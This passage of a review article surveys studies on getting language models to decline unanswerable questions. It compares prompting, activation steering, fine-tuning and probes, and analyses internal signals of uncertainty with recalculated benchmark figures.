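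They found their features with a separate set of questions about images, keeping only the cases in which the model had chosen correctly. They took the three features most typical of correct abstentions and the three most typical of correct answers. At test time they added the directions of the first three and subtracted those of the other three at every token of the prompt, including the image.

They also scale the steering with a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how active the abstention features already are on the current question. By the gate's formula, a question with the average reading for correct abstentions gets about 88 per cent of the full steering strength, and one with the average reading for correct answers gets about 12 per cent. In principle, a gate like this can improve selection, because it steers more strongly on doubtful questions.

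The competing prompt tells the model not to guess and to respond with exactly "unanswerable" if an object is missing, the question makes no sense or the answer needs knowledge not in the image. The table includes several steering strengths. Hasanov and colleagues chose a strength of 5 using separate validation questions.

| LLaVA on UNK-VQA | Answerable: right | Unanswerable: declined | Harmonic mean |
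|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt, no steering | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2 |
| Steering, strength 1 | 35.7% | 38.1% | 36.9 |
| Steering, strength 3 | 33.4% | 44.8% | 38.3 |
| Steering, strength 5 | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7 |
| Steering, strength 7 | 29.5% | 54.4% | 38.2 |
| Abstention prompt | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5 |
| Prompt and steering | 4.0% | 95.8% | 7.6 |

The harmonic mean of the two accuracies falls towards zero when either one does, so a model that declines everything scores poorly. The abstention prompt nearly tripled the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 37.5 to 6.1 per cent. Steering changed both figures gradually, and adding it to the prompt lowered accuracy on answerable questions slightly further.

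The collapse is partly due to how the harmonic mean is defined. It relies on the dataset's labels, under which a question is answerable if the picture supports an answer, even if this model cannot find it. LLaVA got 37.5 per cent of the answerable questions right, barely better than the third it would get by picking at random among the three ordinary options, so it had good reason to decline most of them.

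### The comparison at matched accuracy

In that table, the model answers very different numbers of questions with the prompt than with steering. Hasanov and colleagues do not publish coverage, but they publish results at several steering strengths. The next table uses linear interpolation between neighbouring strengths to estimate how steering would perform at a strength that matches the prompt's accuracy on answerable questions. It also adds MM-UPD, a benchmark that pairs each solvable question about an image with an unsolvable version.

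| LLaVA | Answerable: right (both methods) | Unanswerable: declined, with prompt | Unanswerable: declined, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA | 6% | 94% | about 91% |
| MM-UPD, correct option missing | 76% | 56% | about 48% |
| MM-UPD, options don't fit the question | 74% | 87% | about 86% |
| MM-UPD, question doesn't fit the image | 63% | 97% | about 94% |

(The UNK-VQA row uses steering without a sparse autoencoder, because the other sweep stops at much weaker settings. The caption of the MM-UPD sweep says that the abstention prompt was on, but its figures match the ones for steering alone.)

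When steering made the model as cautious as the prompt did, it was no better than the prompt in any of the four tests and clearly worse when the correct option was missing. So the prompt's main fault on UNK-VQA was that it made the model far too cautious, and developers had no setting to reduce that caution.

Steering had an advantage at milder settings, which the prompt couldn't reach, but the advantage varied. Hasanov and colleagues also tried a cruder method that adds a fixed bonus to the model's score for the abstention option. With a bonus of 1, the model got 31.2 per cent of answerable questions right and declined 43.3 per cent of unanswerable ones, about seven percentage points fewer than with steering at strength 5. With a bonus of 2, it got 29.4 per cent right and declined 53.8 per cent, nearly the same as with steering at strength 7.

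MM-UPD's main score, dual accuracy, counts a pair only if the model answers the solvable question correctly and declines to answer the unsolvable one. Averaged over the three parts, it was 38.4 per cent with no intervention, 44.4 with steering, 46.8 with the prompt and 49.2 with both. Steering scored higher than the prompt only where the question didn't fit the image, by 57.6 to 52.3 per cent. In Hasanov and colleagues' figures, the prompt scored higher in the other two parts, although they write that steering improved on it in all three.

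They also put more effort into tuning the steering than the prompt. For LLaVA, they searched 216 combinations of steering settings: three layers, three numbers of features, four strengths, three ways of combining the features, and a gate turned on or off. They report one wording of the prompt.

The prompt's effect clearly depended on its wording and on the model. The same prompt that made LLaVA decline almost every question on UNK-VQA had little effect on Qwen3.5 2B, which declined 16.4 per cent of the unanswerable questions with the prompt and 12.6 per cent without it. Steering raised the share declined to 50.9 per cent, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 43.4 to 32.4 per cent.

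Changing only the label of the abstention option also had a large effect. With neither prompt nor steering, LLaVA declined 33.2 per cent of the unanswerable questions when the label was "Unanswerable" and 46.1 per cent when it was "The image does not provide enough information". The researchers report that steering improved the harmonic mean by at least 3.3 points under every label, but the harmonic means they give for the second label don't follow from the accuracies beside them. Recalculating from those accuracies gives 38.4 without steering and 36.4 with it, so if the accuracies are right, steering lowered the harmonic mean for this label.

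Steering did better than prompting on text. On three sets of maths problems from AbstentionBench, some with information missing, Qwen3.5 2B scored higher on both measures when steered than when prompted.

| Qwen3.5 2B on maths problems | Answerable: right | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt, no steering | 71.3% | 71.0% |
| Abstention prompt | 67.5% | 82.4% |
| Steering | 69.2% | 88.2% |
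| Prompt and steering | 50.7% | 93.2% |

This is steering's clearest advantage over an instruction in the study, but it may depend on how similar the questions are, because the researchers found the features for this test with another set of maths problems that included unanswerable ones. On MuSiQue, where the model has to combine facts from several passages, both the prompt and steering had a lower harmonic mean than the unmodified model. In all of these tests, the answer is missing from a picture, passage or problem, so they don't measure how either method handles facts the model never learned.

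### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning for refusing a topic

Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning as ways to make models refuse questions on a chosen harmless topic, such as rivers, rather than questions they cannot answer. A model made to refuse questions about rivers should also refuse questions about particular rivers, such as the Nile, but should still answer questions about oceans or about bodies of water in general. The study took 394 topics from a knowledge graph, which records, for example, that the Nile is a river and a river is a body of water, and used GPT-4o to write the questions.

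The researchers' steering method uses two vectors. One represents the topic, and the program compares it with the activations on each new question to decide whether the question is about that topic. If it is, the program adds the second vector, which produces the refusal. The researchers derived this vector from a dataset on refusing harmful requests. The decision to refuse depends only on the first vector, so it isn't affected by how strongly the program adds the second.

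The researchers report how often each model refused narrower topics, which it should refuse, and how often it answered neighbouring and broader topics, which it should answer. The difference between the refusal rates for these two groups works like J, and the table gives it for the four open models.

| Refusal rate on narrower topics minus rate on neighbouring and broader ones | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
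|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Instruction with six worked examples | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Steering with two vectors | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Fine-tuning, then preference tuning | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

Steering gave nearly the same result in every model, while the results of prompting varied widely. In Llama 3.1 8B the plain instruction did slightly better than steering and fine-tuning. In Gemma 2 2B it had almost no effect, and the model refused only 25 per cent of questions on the topic it was supposed to avoid. With worked examples, it refused 99 per cent of those questions, but also most of the neighbouring ones. GPT-4o, which the researchers could only prompt, scored 0.65 with the plain instruction and 0.74 with examples, higher than any method in the open models.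 The researchers conclude that no single technique is always better.

These results are weak evidence about how models handle questions they cannot answer. A model told to avoid rivers only has to recognize whether a question is about rivers, whereas a model told to decline what it doesn't know has to judge its own knowledge. A method that does well at one task may do badly at the other. The researchers counted refusals with a phrase-matching rule, which was 94 per cent accurate on a sample they checked by hand but would miss some expressions of doubt.

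None of these steering studies compares prompting, steering and training on the same unknown questions with the model answering the same share of them under each method. Vasisht and colleagues include all three methods but not unknown questions. Hasanov and colleagues use unanswerable questions but no model trained to abstain, and they compare their methods without matching how cautious each one makes the model. Che and Li compare steering only with an unsteered model, as do Itai and colleagues. Studies of the trained methods have so far compared them with prompts and external filters but not with steering. A fair test could use Zhang and colleagues' set-up, adjusting the steering strength until the steered model answers the same share of questions as the prompted model, and then as the trained one.

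### A prompt as steering that varies by token

A prompt also changes a model's activations, since the model processes the instruction along with everything that follows it. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, use this fact to describe prompting as a form of steering. They first let the model write a reply with an extra instruction in the prompt. They then feed the same reply through the model after the original prompt, without the instruction, and subtract one set of activations from the other at each token. If Aᵢ is the activation vector of a layer at the reply's i-th token, the effect of the instruction is

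Δᵢ = Aᵢ(with instruction) − Aᵢ(without instruction).

Ordinary steering adds the same vector at the same strength to every token it acts on. If prompting worked that way, Δᵢ would be the same throughout the reply. Heyman and Vandeputte measured Δᵢ in Llama 3.2 3B with prompts that asked for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), and found that the instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. They found the same variation in other models and for other traits, though abstention was not one of their examples.

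They built a steering method that copies this pattern. It keeps a single vector z but calculates a separate strength for each token from the activations at that token:

strength = α × max(0, Aᵢ · w + b).

Here α is the overall strength, and the method fits w, b and z to reproduce the prompt's effect. Where the activations don't match the pattern that w picks out, the strength is zero and the method leaves the token unchanged. Heyman and Vandeputte report that such models outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks and compared favourably with prompting on two of them. They had set out to explain why steering usually doesn't work as well as a prompt, and the variation in strength across tokens is probably part of the reason.

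An abstention prompt might push the activations towards "I don't know" by the same amount whatever the question, which would only make the model more cautious. Or it might push harder when the activations already carry signs of doubt, which would improve the model's choice of which questions to decline. The nearly constant d′ in Li and colleagues' results fits the first possibility better, but that evidence comes from replies, not activations. Researchers could test this directly by comparing Δᵢ at the start of the reply between questions the model would get right and questions it would get wrong.

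The method might even do better than the prompt it copies, because Heyman and Vandeputte can drop the replies in which the instruction failed and base the steering only on the successes. For abstention, researchers could keep the cases in which "answer only if certain" led the model to withhold a wrong answer and discard those in which it withheld a right one.

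## Studies of model internals: why an instructed model still answers

An instruction to answer only when certain can fail for two reasons. The model's activations may contain no signal that it will get a question wrong, in which case no wording could help. Or they may contain such a signal, but it has too little influence on the reply. The second happened when the reasoning model s1.1 wrote that the ladder problem lacked the ladder's length and then answered it anyway. To find out how common this is, researchers usually train a probe to detect the signal, like the small classifier that Zhang and colleagues applied to a model's internal state, and compare its predictions with the model's replies.

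### What a hint in the prompt changes

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) compared two prompts on questions about supplied passages. With the first, they only asked the model for an answer. In the second, they added a hint telling it what to reply if the question was unanswerable. They tested three instruction-tuned models of 11 to 30 billion parameters on SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. About 69 per cent of the questions in the Natural Questions set are unanswerable, and for these the researchers paired each search with a similar passage that lacked the answer.

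The researchers trained the probe on the last layer's activations at the first token of the reply, using 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions. The table gives F1 scores for detecting unanswerable questions. The last column, calculated from the test set sizes, is the score for labeling every question unanswerable.

| F1 (%) | Replies, no hint | Replies, with hint | Probe, no hint | Probe, with hint | Always "unanswerable" |
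|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 11B, SQuAD 2.0 | 37.3 | 91.5 | 89.9 | 89.4 | 66.7 |
| Flan-T5 11B, Natural Questions | 5.7 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 86.2 | 81.6 |
| Flan-T5 11B, MuSiQue | 8.2 | 74.7 | 77.5 | 77.3 | 57.4 |
| OPT-IML 30B, SQuAD 2.0 | 43.9 | 85.4 | 82.8 | 83.9 | 66.7 |
| OPT-IML 30B, Natural Questions | 21.8 | 85.3 | 85.5 | 86.2 | 81.6 |
| OPT-IML 30B, MuSiQue | 17.1 | 54.1 | 75.5 | 84.9 | 57.4 |

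The hint raised the replies' scores by 37 to 80 points but barely changed the probe's, except for OPT-IML on MuSiQue. Most of the signal was therefore present without the hint, and the hint mainly increased its influence on the reply. With the hint, Flan-T5's replies were about as good as the probe on all three sets, so this probe detected hardly any information that the replies didn't already use. The Natural Questions scores are weak evidence about selection, because they are only a few points above those of the program that always abstains.

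OPT-IML on MuSiQue is the clearest case of an instructed model that still answers. With the hint, the probe scored 84.9 but the replies scored only 54.1, below the program that always abstains. Flan-T5 had a lower probe score on MuSiQue but much better replies. A probe's success at detecting unanswerable questions therefore poorly predicts whether the model will act on the same information when told to.

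The hint also had a cost. Exact-match accuracy on the answerable questions fell by an average of 7.1 per cent.

Slobodkin and colleagues also tested whether the signal affects the replies, since a probe could pick up information that the model never uses. They made the smallest change to Flan-UL2's last-layer activations that prevents any linear classifier from telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. On SQuAD 2.0, with the plain prompt, the replies' F1 score fell from 50.1 to 31.2, so the replies did depend partly on the signal. The change also did some other damage, lowering exact-match accuracy on answerable questions from 87.1 to 82.0 per cent. The last layer is only one step from the choice of a word, so a signal found there may already be close to a tendency to write "unanswerable".

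Flan-UL2 sometimes answered a question even though an abstention was among its top candidate replies. It wrote its replies with beam search, which keeps several candidates and outputs the most probable. When the researchers kept three candidates and counted the model as detecting an unanswerable question if any candidate was an abstention, the F1 score rose from 50.1 to 65.4.

### A signal whose level shifts

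In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) looked for the signal only in models that had received an instruction. Their prompt told Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B to check whether the passage could answer the question and to reply "unanswerable" if it could not. They built difference vectors, as in activation steering, at every layer and at several token positions just before the reply, then chose the one that most increased the probability of "unanswerable" when added to the activations.

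To classify a new question, the researchers measured how far its activations pointed along this vector and compared the result with a cut-off. When the vector came from the same dataset as the questions, the method detected an average of 84 per cent of the unanswerable ones with Llama and 82 per cent with Gemma. Both models identified fewer in their own replies to the same prompt. Unlike Flan-T5, these two models did not make full use of the signal even when told to abstain. The vector had an advantage over the instruction, however, because the researchers set its cut-off using 800 labelled questions.

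The cut-off mattered a great deal. The next table shows the results for Llama when Lavi and colleagues applied a vector from one dataset to another, first with the old cut-off and then with one reset for the new dataset.

| Llama 3 8B | Unanswerable: flagged | Answerable: flagged | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 vector on MuSiQue, old cut-off | 97.9% | 83.6% | 0.14 |
| Same vector, cut-off reset | 76.7% | 22.8% | 0.54 |
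| MuSiQue vector on SQuAD 2.0, old cut-off | 18.5% | 0.4% | 0.18 |
| Same vector, cut-off reset | 78.1% | 13.0% | 0.65 |

The vector still separated answerable from unanswerable questions, but the threshold between them had shifted. A model that relied on this signal with one fixed threshold would decline nearly everything in one dataset and almost nothing in the other. This may partly explain why one instruction can work well on some questions and badly on others. But Lavi and colleagues did not test that idea, and adding the vector to the activations raised abstention almost equally on answerable and unanswerable questions.

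### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tried to trace how the signal loses its influence before the model replies. They studied ten instruction-tuned models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, from five families, on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The questions in SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue come with passages, while those in Known Unknown Questions are about matters that nobody can settle.

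Before a model writes anything, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score for coming next. The researchers listed 17 tokens that typically open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Insufficient" and the "I" of "I don't know". They treated every other token as the start of an answer and defined

margin = highest score of any answering token − highest score of any abstaining token.

The margin is the score of the best answering token minus the score of the best abstaining token, so scores of 21 and 18 give a margin of 3. A positive margin indicates that the model is about to answer, and a negative one that it is about to abstain. The sign of the margin matched the model's full reply in 97.6 per cent of cases.

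They used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the margin separates the two kinds of question. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. It averaged 0.811 over the 30 pairs of model and dataset and ranged from 0.640 to 0.913. The margin still favoured answering on 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions.

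Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a failure of control rather than knowledge, because the models answer despite a signal that they should not. But by the same figures, the models were about to decline 29 per cent of the answerable questions. Overall, they were as likely to abstain wrongly as to answer wrongly, so pushing them to abstain more in general would have replaced wrong answers with wrong abstentions.

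#### Early commitment and late correction

Each layer of these models contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a block called an MLP, which processes the result. Every head and MLP adds a vector to a running total, and the token scores are computed from the final total. The margin is therefore roughly the sum of each component's contribution.

To find the components that matter, the researchers gave each of the 70 to 90 most promising ones a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated this with a pressure pushing all the gates open, and again with one pushing them all shut. The components whose gates resisted form the commit-abstain circuit, which contains between 2.0 and 11.8 per cent of a model's components, with a median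 of 5.2.

On unanswerable questions, the running total favoured answering through the first 80 per cent of the layers, whether or not the model went on to abstain. When the model abstained, the total then dropped sharply below zero. When it answered, the total kept rising until about 90 per cent of the way through, then dropped too little to prevent an answer. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that commitment to an answer builds up early and that the correction comes late and is often too weak.

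The running total supports this account, although it includes only what each component adds directly to the final scores, not what it passes on to later components. The researchers' labels for the components are harder to accept. They call a component abstention-promoting if its contribution to the margin is larger on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. Their worked example contributes +0.3 on answerable questions and +1.5 on unanswerable ones, so it pushes towards answering in both cases, and more strongly on the questions the model should decline. By the same rule, a component that contributed nothing on answerable questions and −3 on unanswerable ones would count as commitment-promoting, although it does what a good abstention signal should do.

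This may explain a result the researchers found counterintuitive. When they removed the commitment-promoting components, the models switched from abstaining to answering on 31.7 per cent of the test questions and from answering to abstaining on only 3.4 per cent. AUROC also fell by 0.17 on average. One would expect this if many of these components were helping the models detect unanswerable questions. The finding that commitment-promoting components tend to come in earlier layers is therefore weak evidence that commitment itself comes early.

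Strengthening the abstention-promoting components up to threefold worked like the other ways of making a model more cautious. Wrongly answered questions fell from 29.6 to 19.7 per cent, but wrongly declined ones rose from 32.0 to 41.5 per cent, so J stayed at about 0.38 or 0.39.

#### The 12-point gain

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small neural network to decide when to abstain, using the contributions of the circuit's components as its input. Its accuracy on the test questions was 12.2 points higher than that of deciding by the sign of the margin. The table breaks down the results. The network's figure for unanswerable questions is calculated from its overall accuracy, because half of the questions were unanswerable.

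| Average of ten models and three datasets | Sign of the margin | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: wrongly answered | 29.6% | about 24.5% |
| Answerable: wrongly declined | 32.0% | 12.7% |
| Accuracy | 69.2% | 81.4% |
| J | 0.38 | 0.63 |

About four-fifths of the gain came from answering questions that the models would have needlessly declined. The network prevented relatively few hallucinations, but it distinguished better between the two kinds of question, raising d′ from about 1.0 to 1.8. The abstention instruction in Li and colleagues' tests left d′ almost unchanged.

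The result also gives a rough estimate of how often the models had a signal but failed to use it. They made about 31 errors per 100 questions, and the network removed 12 of them. So in at least about 40 per cent of the errors, the activations contained useful information that did not determine the reply. The other 19 errors may be due to missing information, wrong labels or a signal that the network failed to find. A similar network trained on random components outside the circuit did no better than the margin, at 69 per cent. But an existing detector that used the models' full activations reached about 79 per cent, so most of the unused information can be found without identifying the circuit.

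The network removed about three-quarters of the errors on Known Unknown Questions and only a quarter on SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. The high figure may be partly due to the style of the questions, since the researchers trained the network on the same datasets and questions about unsolved problems often have a recognizable style. Some labels are also debatable. In one of the paper's two case studies, the question was whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3.2 3B replied that data sharing and patient engagement could, which counts as a failure to abstain, though many readers would accept the answer. In the other, the question implied that a party's leading politicians had returned to parliament. Ministral 3B replied that they had not, which also counted as a failure, although the judge in AbstentionBench would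 probably have accepted it as a correction of a false premise.

#### Whether the prompt asked for abstention

Nguyen and colleagues describe their set-up only as "zero-shot inference", meaning a prompt without examples, and do not print the prompts, so it is unclear whether the models were told or allowed to abstain. There are two weak signs that they were. The listed abstentions include phrases such as "Unanswerable based on context", which chat models rarely write unless a prompt asks for something similar. The models also declined 29 per cent of the answerable questions, whereas the uninstructed models in Li and colleagues' tests declined 3 to 6 per cent, though on different questions.

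If the prompts asked for abstention, the circuit describes what happens inside a model that answers despite the instruction. Otherwise, it describes only a model's default behaviour, and the results with Slobodkin and colleagues' hint suggest that one added sentence could have prevented many of the wrong answers. Either way, the study cannot show what an instruction changes, because that would require computing the margin for the same questions with and without one. If the instruction lowered every margin by about the same amount, AUROC would stay the same and only the cut-off would move. If it lowered the margin more on unanswerable questions, AUROC would rise.

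### Confidence in answers to factual questions

In all these experiments, the answer was missing from the passage or unknown to everyone. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* covers the harder case, where every question has an answer that the model may or may not know. The researchers first tested whether confidence guides abstention when the prompt states no confidence threshold, then ran experiments with stated thresholds.

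One study turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test. For example, a question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the options are Michael Sugeno (the right answer), Linus Pauling, Kazuo Tanaka and "Golden Gate". GPT-4o first answered 1,000 such questions with no option to abstain. Its confidence was the rescaled probability it gave to its chosen option, and this separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90.

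The researchers then added a fifth option for abstaining. In the new prompt, they warned the model that some questions might have no correct option, told it to choose the fifth if it saw no clearly correct answer, and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry". In fact, every question still had a correct option.

| GPT-4o, per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 64 | 36 | 0 |
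| Fifth option and instruction | 30 | 13 | 57 |

GPT-4o's confidence in the first run predicted its abstentions in the second far better than the question's difficulty, its topic or how easily a search could find the answer. At about 77 per cent confidence, the model abstained half the time, and each further ten points of confidence lowered the chance of abstention by about 12 points. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence that the model applies a threshold to its confidence.

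The published counts show how loosely it did so. If we assume that the instruction only made GPT-4o withhold some of its original answers, it withheld 63 per cent of the wrong ones and 53 per cent of the right ones, giving a J of only 0.10. A filter that withheld the least confident answers until coverage was equally low would have had a J of about 0.57, and over 90 per cent of the remaining answers would have been right, compared with 69 per cent under the instruction. This estimate assumes normal curves, as d′ does, and ignores changes of answer, although GPT-4o's preferred real option differed from its first choice on 18 per cent of the questions. Neither simplification is likely to explain so large a gap.

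In this study, the model had a strong signal about its own errors but made little use of it when deciding whether to abstain. One reason may be that other signals also influence the decision. The researchers asked each model in a separate conversation to rate its confidence in words. This rating helped predict abstention even after they took the probabilities into account, although it was worse than the probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones. The warning about missing options may also have caused abstentions unrelated to whether GPT-4o could answer the question.

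To test whether confidence has a causal effect on abstention, the researchers added a confidence vector to the activations of Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained 66.5 per cent of the time at the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0 per cent at the strongest push towards high confidence. They had computed the vector by taking activations on questions where the model strongly preferred its best answer to the abstention option, and subtracting activations on questions where the preference was slight. The vector's definition therefore already includes the tendency to abstain, which makes the effect less surprising. The same problem affects their estimate that two-thirds of the effect occurred through changes in confidence, because their measure of confidence includes the probability of the abstention option.

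Steering also did little to improve the model's choice of which questions to answer. Between the two extremes of steering, the share of questions answered fell from 93 to 33.5 per cent, but accuracy on those questions rose only from 53.7 to 59.2 per cent. The finding also does not cover models that ignore the instruction. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on 4 per cent of the questions with the fifth option, and the researchers left it out of their analyses.

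### From unanswerable questions to missing facts

A signal that a passage lacks the answer may be largely unrelated to a signal that the model doesn't know a fact. A model can detect a missing answer by comparing the question with the passage, but it has no such text to compare with when it has to judge whether it knows a fact.

Lavi and colleagues tested how well their passage-based vectors work on other kinds of question. On SelfAware, whose unanswerable questions are mostly philosophical, subjective or scientifically unsettled, the F1 score was 71 to 79 per cent after they reset the cut-off. On CREPE, a set of questions from online forums, some with false premises, it was 59 to 62 per cent. Neither dataset separates out ordinary facts that one model has learned and another has not. Nguyen and colleagues expressly exclude wrong answers to answerable questions from their account, and Slobodkin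 and colleagues limit theirs to questions about a supplied text.

Evidence that models have a usable signal about missing facts therefore has to come from elsewhere. GPT-4o's option probabilities are one source, but they depend on a list of options, which ordinary questions don't have. The probe in Zhang and colleagues' experiment worked on open-ended factual questions and selected answers about as well as semantic entropy. But researchers had to train the probe, whereas a prompted model has to connect the signal to its reply without that training. Moon's small models barely used a probability even when the prompt stated it, so we shouldn't assume that a model can act on whatever a probe can find.

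A direct test would train a probe on SQuAD 2.0 while the model has an abstention instruction, then reset the cut-off and apply the probe to the same model's right and wrong answers to PopQA questions. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that the two signals are unrelated, and that the circuit and the passage-based vectors explain little about why a model makes up a person's birthday. If the AUROC were high, the next step would be to vary the wording of the instruction and check whether the replies became as accurate as the probe, as Flan-T5's did on passages.
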